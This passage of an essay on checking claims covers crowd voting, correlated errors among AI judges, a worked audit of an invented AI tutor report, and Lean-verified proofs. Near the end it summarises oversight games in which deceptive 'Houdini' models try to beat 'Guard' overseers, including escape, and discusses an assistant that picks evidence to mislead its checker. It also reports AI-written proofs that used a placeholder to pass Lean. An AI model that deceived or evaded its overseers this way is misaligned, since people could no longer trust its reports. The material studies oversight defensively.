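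| Number of people voting | All mistakes independent | Misleading evidence fools everyone in one case in five | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

In the middle column, everyone is wrong in the 20% of cases with misleading evidence. In the other 80%, each person independently makes a mistake 12.5% of the time, so the individual error rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. Voting removes nearly all of the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones, so the group is right at most 80% of the time.

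Unanimity can even be a bad sign. If nine people's mistakes were independent, their unanimous verdict would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In the middle column it would be right only about 55% of the time, because misleading evidence always produces a unanimous verdict, while independent mistakes usually leave at least one person who disagrees. Real evidence rarely misleads everybody, but the scanner claim came close for a few hours.

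Public discussion makes shared mistakes more likely, because people see other answers before they give their own. Ten Reddit posts naming the same person are a weaker reason to investigate them than ten FBI tips from people who have never spoken to each other, because nine of the posters may have read the name in the first post. A larger group is also more likely to make a false accusation when one person's suggestion is enough to start one. The any-yes rule worked for map squares because an expert could quickly discard a wrong square, and the mistake harmed nobody.

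### How the Sedition Hunters handled names

Crowds can find people from a photo. In a 2012 competition, the Tag Challenge, teams had 12 hours to find five people playing jewel thieves in five cities, using only a mugshot of each. The winning team paid people for photos and for recruiting others, and found three of the five. Its members became more selective about whom they contacted as the competition approached, according to Scientific American's *Crowdsourcing in Manhunts Can Work*. Team member Iyad Rahwan thought that Boston showed a trade-off between mobilising as many people as possible and mobilising a smaller, reliable and well-informed group.

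The Sedition Hunters tried to have both. This community formed on Twitter in January 2021 to identify people who had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Sedition Hunters*, studied a year of its activity and described several practices that the crowd in Boston had lacked:

- **Private tips.** The community made "Do You Know" posters of suspects, which asked anyone who recognised a person to contact the FBI. Many posters told people not to post names on social media.
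- **Nicknames.** Members tracked an unidentified person by an FBI number or by a hashtag based on appearance, such as #lordlonghair. They could then link pictures of one person from many videos without naming anyone.
- **Shared records.** They kept spreadsheets of suspects and important video frames. One website placed more than 8,000 videos on a map in chronological order.
- **Limits on face recognition.** The author of a face comparison tool let users find similar faces in the footage but avoided linking the faces to names, because of the risk of misidentification.

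These practices separate two questions that the crowd in Boston had merged. Anyone can check from the footage whether the same man appears in two videos, and a mistake does little harm while he has only a nickname. Identifying him requires outside evidence, and naming the wrong man can ruin an innocent person's life. Private tips also keep people's suggestions independent, since nobody can copy a name they haven't seen. A wrong tip may still lead the FBI to question an innocent person, but the FBI can check it without making the name public.

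Yu and colleagues write that the community contributed to numerous arrests, but they measured tweet topics and retweet connections, not arrests. They collected 321,662 tweets by 65,282 users. All but about 25,000 of the tweets were retweets, and they used a program to group the original ones by topic. The most prominent topics were about sharing information on suspects, though the program could not assign almost half of the tweets to any topic. About 63% of the accounts were connected by retweets to only one other account, and fewer than 2% were connected to more than ten.

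Yu and colleagues did not count how many of the Sedition Hunters' identifications were right, so the study can't show that the group's practices made it more accurate. The group also had advantages that the crowd in Boston lacked. It worked for months rather than hours, and it had an enormous amount of footage, much of it filmed by the rioters. Nothing enforced the rule against naming people, and Yu and colleagues warn that serious mistakes could easily happen again. They also point out that a community centred on a few influential accounts is an attractive target for disinformation. If one of those accounts makes a mistake, thousands of people will share it.

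### Experts directing trained novices

Two members of the same team also tested much closer supervision. For *OSINT Research Studios*, Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024) trained 30 computer science students for half a semester in finding material, analysing sources and images, fact-checking and geolocation. The students also learned ethical rules, such as not hacking and not interacting with the people they were investigating. Then five professionals (a fact-checker, a police officer, a human rights investigator and two journalists) each led them through part of a real investigation.

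Each session lasted 75 minutes. The expert explained the question and divided the work among about eight teams, for example by assigning each team a European country to search for anti-vaccine protests. The students entered their findings in a form that required an archived link. The expert read the entries as they came in, asked for more evidence, and redirected teams that had misunderstood. In one comment, the expert asked whether a team could quickly verify that a scene was in Brussels, "or at least Belgium".

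The students made 196 submissions in the five sessions, and the experts wrote comments on 112 of them. The police officer wanted photos and videos from one mountain range on certain dates. He received 29 submissions, compared with 15 from an earlier appeal to the public. He estimated that one person would have needed at least a day to do what the students did in an hour.

These figures count all leads, whether or not they were correct. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test the students' accuracy. They relied on the opinions of the experts, who were favourable but said that only a fraction of the submissions were exactly what they wanted. Some students copied news articles without checking them, and some described the visual clues in a picture with notes as vague as "a building".

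The students' own ratings did little to help the experts find weak submissions. Students scored each submission on whether it was specific, relevant and verifiable, and in every session more than half got full marks on all three. Reading everything was also hard work for the experts. The journalist investigating the protests received 71 submissions in about an hour and said he had to work faster than he would alone.

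The researchers also gave each team a separate task so that teams wouldn't duplicate each other's work. This is efficient for finding material, but no team checks another's findings. The expert is the only safeguard against mistakes, and the system is supposed to save the expert's time. Giving a few of the most important items to two teams, without telling either, would take little extra work and would show how often they disagree.

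Both groups left the final decision to someone outside the crowd. The Sedition Hunters sent names to the FBI, and the students sent leads to a professional. Neither study shows how many false accusations this prevented, but handing over the decision addresses the step that caused the harm in Boston and Minneapolis, where people published guesses that nobody else had reviewed.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

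Developers often use one AI model to check another, or have several models vote, because models are far cheaper than people. But because the models have similar training, a panel of nine may be no more independent than nine people who have all read the same tweet.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

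effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; independent errors would have put that figure at about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

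Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, even though most annotators disagreed with them, because the sentence pairs were often ambiguous. But Kohli found much the same on a test with definite answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses. On that test, the panel of nine models was worth 2.0 votes and scored 92.7%, below the best single model's 95.5%.

Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula. This suggests people's errors are more varied, though Kohli may have overstated the difference. He simulated the panels by drawing answers at random from all 100 annotators, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The annotators also worked without seeing each other's answers, unlike people in a Reddit thread.

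Choosing models from different companies might seem an obvious remedy. In Kohli's main test it barely helped, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Claude and Gemini were the most alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at the same question with 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims. They were interested in false agreement, which happens when two models both accept the same false claim, so that nobody gets a warning. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

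false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In one of their measurements, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The formula shows how much such a difference is worth:

| Each model's error rate on false claims | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
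|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Two models from one family with an error rate of 15% miss fewer false claims than two models from different families with an error rate of 20%. The actual benefit of mixing families was even smaller than the table suggests. It was measured with probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. By one method, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. By another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

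More capable models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared mistakes can still fall, but agreement between two good models is less reassuring than it seems.

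Voting can't recover a correct answer that none of the models gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states that any method that picks one model's answer can be right at most 1 − *β* of the time, where *β* is how often all the models are wrong at once. Developers have to measure *β* on the whole panel, because comparing models in pairs doesn't reveal it. Suppose three models are each wrong 20% of the time, and every pair is wrong together 10% of the time. All three might be wrong together 10% of the time, or never. On questions with two possible answers, a majority vote would be wrong 10% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, which is worse than using one model.

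Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The developer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose both models accept the false statement in ten such pairs. If they also accept the true statement in six of the ten, the test will reveal those six errors. It will miss the other four, where both models rejected the true statement. Models that rarely contradict themselves will pass this test even if they share many false beliefs. The commenters in the Boston case were also consistent in their false belief about Tripathi.

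The models in Kohli's and Gorbett's tests judged short statements without looking anything up, so neither study can show whether checkers' mistakes would be more independent if they had different evidence, for example if one read the court filing and another watched the original video. Different evidence led journalists to the right name in Minneapolis. A developer could test this with AI checkers by giving the members of some panels the same documents and the members of others different ones, on claims with known answers, and counting how often every member of a panel is wrong.

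## Applying the workflow to an AI-written report

Suppose a school authority is deciding whether to buy an AI maths tutor for 60,000 pupils and asks an AI research system for advice. This example and all its figures are invented. The system writes a report that recommends buying the tutor. The report contains 400 factual claims, on topics from prices to privacy law, but the recommendation depends mainly on one: "Independent trials show that pupils who use the tutor gain four extra months of maths a year." An official who knows little about education research has to decide whether to believe that claim.

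### Checking the decisive claim

To find the decisive claim, the official takes each main claim and asks whether the authority would still buy the tutor if that claim were false. An AI assistant can then help with every step of the check, but it shouldn't give its own verdict until the official has reached one.

| Step | The assistant may | The official must | The record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
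| State the claim | Split it into parts | Compare the parts with the sentence and add missing ones | The sentence and the parts |
| Trace it | Follow links and search for earlier versions | Decide which sources share an origin | Each source and where it got its information |
| Save it | Archive pages and compute hashes | Read the quoted passages in context | Addresses, dates, hashes and quotations |
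| Match the details | Extract figures and redo sums | Compare the figures with the original tables | The figures and the calculation |
| Test rival explanations | Suggest rivals and argue for each | Look for evidence that fits one but not another | The evidence, and searches that found nothing |
| Conclude | Draft the wording | Decide on each part | The verdicts, confidence levels and what would change them |

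The assistant splits the claim into three parts: there was more than one trial, the trials were independent of the tutor's maker, and the pupils who used the tutor gained four months more than others. The official adds a fourth part, which the sentence only implies: that the tutor caused the difference. The case for buying the tutor depends on it.

The AI report cites a newspaper article, a blog and a research summary. The assistant follows their links and finds that all three describe the same trial, which the maker paid for, so the first two parts are false. The assistant also checks whether the journal has retracted the paper, and the official confirms the answer on the journal's page. This check is worth the minute it takes. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a real paper from May 2025 that reported "large positive" effects on students'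 performance. Other authors had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over doubts about its findings.

In the invented trial, pupils who used the tutor gained 14 points on a maths test over a ten-month school year, and the comparison group gained 11. A typical pupil gains 10 points, or one a month. The AI report subtracted the typical gain from 14 and got four months of extra progress. It should have subtracted the comparison group's gain, which gives three. Every number in the calculation appears in the source, so a checker who only confirmed that would have missed the mistake.

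The official then asks what else could explain the three months. The trial's methods section shows that pupils used the tutor in an extra weekly lesson, so they had five hours of maths a week while the comparison group had four. If learning rose in proportion to lesson time, the comparison group would have gained 11 × 5/4 = 13.75 points with five hours a week, almost as much as the tutor group's 14. Learning probably rises more slowly than that, so the tutor may have helped somewhat. A trial that gave both groups the same hours could separate the tutor's effect from that of the extra lesson. The assistant searches for one but doesn't find any, and the official records the search terms and databases.

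The official corrects the claim to "One trial, paid for by the maker, found a difference of three months, but the pupils who used the tutor also had more lessons." The official is confident of this and marks the tutor's own effect as unknown. The tutor may still be good, but the authority would be wise to run a small trial with equal lesson hours for both groups before buying 60,000 licences.

### Choosing which other claims to check

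Suppose checking the decisive claim took four hours. Even at one hour each, checking the other 399 would take about ten weeks of full-time work, so the official sorts them by how much depends on each and how confident the assistant is. The assistant's confidence should be measured, for example by how often it gives the same verdict in repeated runs, rather than judged from its tone.

The official fully checks every claim that could change the decision, even if the assistant is confident in it, starting with the ones the assistant doubts. If the assistant doubts a claim that hardly matters, deleting it from the report is often easiest. The official checks a random sample of the rest.

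The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the official wants to catch. If 2% of claims are wrong, a randomly chosen claim is right with probability 0.98, and *n* random claims are all right with probability 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, this must be no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3

So the official needs 149 checks. The formula treats the number of claims as unlimited. If a report has exactly 400 claims and eight are wrong, 124 checks are enough, because the official never draws the same claim twice.

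Suppose 15 claims besides the decisive one could change the decision and each take an hour to check, and a quick check of a saved quotation takes six minutes. The whole job then takes 4 + 15 + 15 = 34 hours, less than a working week. Checking only a random sample of 149 claims would have missed the decisive one 63% of the time.

If the official finds no errors in the 149 checks, an error rate above 2% is unlikely, but the report could still contain several false claims. If the official finds six errors, the rate is probably around 4%, and it makes sense to check more claims of the kinds that had errors.

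The calculation also assumes that the official recognises every error. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw only the evidence correctly judged 64% of the doubtful sentences that the AI had got wrong. An official who recognised 64% of errors would find one in only 1.28% of checks, and would need 233 checks for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. An official who spends longer on fewer claims may therefore find as many errors as one who rushes through more.

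### What can settle each kind of claim

The official also needs to know what to check each claim against. The tutor report might contain all of these:

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact | "The maker lost a privacy case in 2024" | Read the ruling | Whether a later court overturned it |
| Calculation or code | "The licences would cost £12 per pupil" | Redo the sum or run the code | Whether the inputs are right |
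| Mathematical proof | "The tutor's timetabling method always finds the cheapest timetable" | Have a program check a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the sentence |
| Forecast | "The price will halve by 2029" | Look at how similar forecasts turned out | Whether this one is right |
| Judgment of quality | "The lessons are engaging" | Have several teachers judge separately | Which teachers to believe if they disagree |
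| A model's account of its own reasons | "I recommended the tutor because it is cheap" | Change the price and run the model again | What happened inside the model |

The investigators' methods fit the top row best. No source can confirm a forecast, but investigators can often find sources for its assumptions. For example, the claim about 2029 may depend on how fast prices have fallen so far, which is a public fact.

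For the bottom row, the official could double the price in the model's source material and run the model several times. If the recommendation never changes, price probably didn't decide it. Asking the model to explain itself again would only produce another explanation to check.

### Proofs that a program can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Tracing claims to their sources is little help in judging whether these proofs are right, because the arguments are new and the manuscripts are the original source. Checking the proofs directly is also hard, because few people could follow many of the arguments.

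About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People easily overlook a wrong sign in a long proof, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

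Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can write a proof of that version that Lean accepts, which protects the reader. It is more dangerous if the formal statement is easier to prove than the intended theorem, because Lean will accept the proof and the theorem will appear to have been checked when it hasn't.

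For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper is meant to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. Xena has no reason to think the remaining papers would fail its tests, but nobody had systematically run those tests on them by mid-November.

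Another paper in the release is about a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from triangles. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) notes that the formal version leaves out the condition that the complex be two-dimensional, an omission that OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Leaving out the condition strengthens a theorem about *all* such shapes, because it then covers more of them, but weakens a theorem that *some* such shape exists, because the shape then has fewer conditions to meet. A checker therefore has to understand how the condition affects the theorem, as well as check whether it is there.

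A formal statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every tutor that costs less than nothing raises test scores" is logically true if no such tutor exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists this among the faults that Lean can't detect. It also mentions an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. This cheat is easy to catch with a command, given in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, that lists everything a proof assumes, including any placeholder.

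Comparing statements is hard even for experts. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates theorems from 50 papers into Lean. Its authors reviewed the translations by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search them for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 translations, which the authors confirmed and fixed. In seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false because it lacked assumptions, mostly trivial ones. This is a good division of labour between an AI and a checker, because a mismatch is hard to find but often easy to confirm once somebody points it out.

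Even confirming a match can take a lot of work. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, which makes sense because a garbled version would probably be false and so impossible to prove.

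Critics can also be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers an earlier set of ten results, argues that someone must test a criticism against the manuscript before counting it as evidence of a mistake. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a preprint arguing that parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof don't match their Lean versions. The preprint keeps this separate from whether the written proof is correct, which is the right way to record such a finding.

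Investigators still need to trace sources to check whether a paper properly credits earlier work, since a plagiarised proof can pass Lean. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI was not following academic norms. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

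### When the answer key is wrong

In physics, a checker can often compare an AI's numerical answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems with numerical answers that were hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right.

The researchers at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they checked these with the experts who had written them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers all matched the corrected solutions. A later automated analysis found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, so the researchers accepted more than one answer for them.

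Such cases will become more common as AI improves. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4% of questions and an AI on 2%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 5.9% of questions, and the AI will be right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. A checker who always trusts the key would count all of them as AI mistakes and put the AI's error rate at 5.9%, about three times the true rate. Always trusting the AI over an expert would be just as bad. Each disagreement needs to be checked again, preferably by someone who doesn't know which answer came from the AI.

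The weaker agents' mistakes also show why calculations need their own check. One problem was set in four-dimensional space-time, but the most relevant paper covered five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's formulas without adapting them. A checker who only traced the formulas to the paper would have found them correctly copied, even though they were wrong for the problem.

Chandra and colleagues had an answer key only for calculations. They also observed that agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and dwell on details that people might find uninteresting, but they acknowledged that they couldn't quantify this. An official has the same difficulty checking a claim that the tutor's lessons are engaging.

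### When the system is far more capable than the checker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens to oversight as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the Guard's chance of winning is:

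*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the Houdini's rating in the game minus the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time if the two ratings are equal, 24% of the time at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

A model's rating in a game isn't the same as its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from a public ranking of chatbots. Some games favour the Guard, so a less capable Guard can still do well. The researchers also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed. They used the measured ratings to estimate the Guard side's chance of success with the best number of steps, when the final Houdini was 400 points more capable in general:

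| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the comparison favors debate because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. It is more encouraging for debate that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges.

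Nested steps help only when the Guard's job is the easier one. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. In a single step, the Guard then has a 50% chance of beating a Houdini 400 points more capable. Splitting the gap into two equal steps gives the Guard a 200-point advantage in each, and it wins both with probability 0.76², or about 58%. Without the initial advantage, the Guard succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Investigators create such an advantage when they turn a long search into a quick check, which is some reason to think that their methods could help against a more capable system.

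These percentages don't predict how often people will fail. All the players were language models, the Houdinis acted deceptively only because the researchers told them to, and the games were simple. The Guards also had no outside records to consult. In the debates, the judge couldn't see the article the question was about, whereas an investigator would have asked for it.

Random sampling stops working if the checker recognises too few of the false claims they check. An official who recognises only one false claim in ten could check all 400 claims in the tutor report, eight of them false, and still have a 43% chance of noticing none of the false ones (0.9⁸). More checking by the same person would hardly help. The official would need evidence that makes errors easier to recognise, or someone else would need to do the checking.

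An assistant that selects evidence to mislead is harder to catch than one that makes honest mistakes, because its errors would not be scattered at random. Checking a sample of claims can show roughly how common false ones are, but it can easily miss a single false claim on a decisive point. Several parts of the workflow help. The official, not the assistant, chooses which claims are decisive and draws the sample after the report is finished. Someone who hasn't seen the report searches separately for evidence on the decisive claim, ideally with different tools. The official also decides in advance what evidence should exist if the claim were false, which makes it easier to notice when the assistant's selection doesn't include it. These steps would not reliably prevent deception by a system far more capable than the people checking it.

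### An experiment to test the workflow

Researchers could test the workflow on AI reports about subjects where experts can establish the answers. They would randomly assign non-experts to four groups and give every group the same time per claim, since the workflow might otherwise do better only because it took longer.

- One group reads the AI's answer and its argument, then searches the web however it likes.
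- Another sees saved quotations from the sources, but no argument or verdict.
- A third follows the whole workflow with an assistant.
- The last follows the whole workflow without one.

The baseline is the score from accepting everything the AI states, so it needs no participants. Comparing the third group with the second would show whether the extra steps help beyond good quotations alone, and comparing the third with the fourth would show how much the assistant contributes.

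The researchers should score claims that the AI got right and wrong separately. Let *a* be the share of the AI's claims that are true, *w* the share of false claims that participants reject, and *f* the share of true claims that they wrongly reject. Participants beat the baseline on overall accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *f*

If the AI is right 90% of the time and participants wrongly reject 5% of true claims, they have to catch more than 45% of the false ones to beat the baseline of accepting every claim. If the AI is right 98% of the time, they can't beat the baseline even by catching every false claim unless they reject fewer than about 2% of the true ones. Overall accuracy also weights both mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Elasky and colleagues point out that wrongly approving an answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable,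 while wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. In their successful pairings, adding a critic cut wrong approvals by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed wrong rejections.

The trial needs enough false claims to measure how often participants catch them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share caught, each group needs about 170 judgments of false claims, and more if each person judges several. If 2% of the claims were false, each group would have to make 8,500 judgments in total to include that many. If the researchers made 20% of the claims false, each group would need only 850, but participants might become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. A smaller trial at a realistic error rate could show how much this affects the results.

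Besides accuracy and time, the researchers should measure whether participants who are 90% confident are right about 90% of the time. They should also give each participant's record to a stranger and see whether the stranger can repeat the check. A few weeks later, participants could check new claims without the assistant to test whether they had learned anything lasting.

To build the answer key, two experts should answer each question separately, without seeing the AI's answer, and a third should review their disagreements. The experts should then re-examine the cases where the AI and the key disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. Re-examining only the disagreements, as Chandra and colleagues seem to have done, would find the key's errors that count against the AI but miss errors that the AI and the key share. Shared errors are unlikely to matter when the answer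 is a long decimal number, but they matter a great deal when it is a yes-or-no verdict.

The researchers should run the experiment separately for public facts, calculations and judgments of quality, because the workflow could work well for one and fail for another. A later round could include an assistant instructed to mislead. If participants who follow the whole workflow catch no more false claims than those who see only quotations, officials should skip the extra steps and use the time to check more claims.
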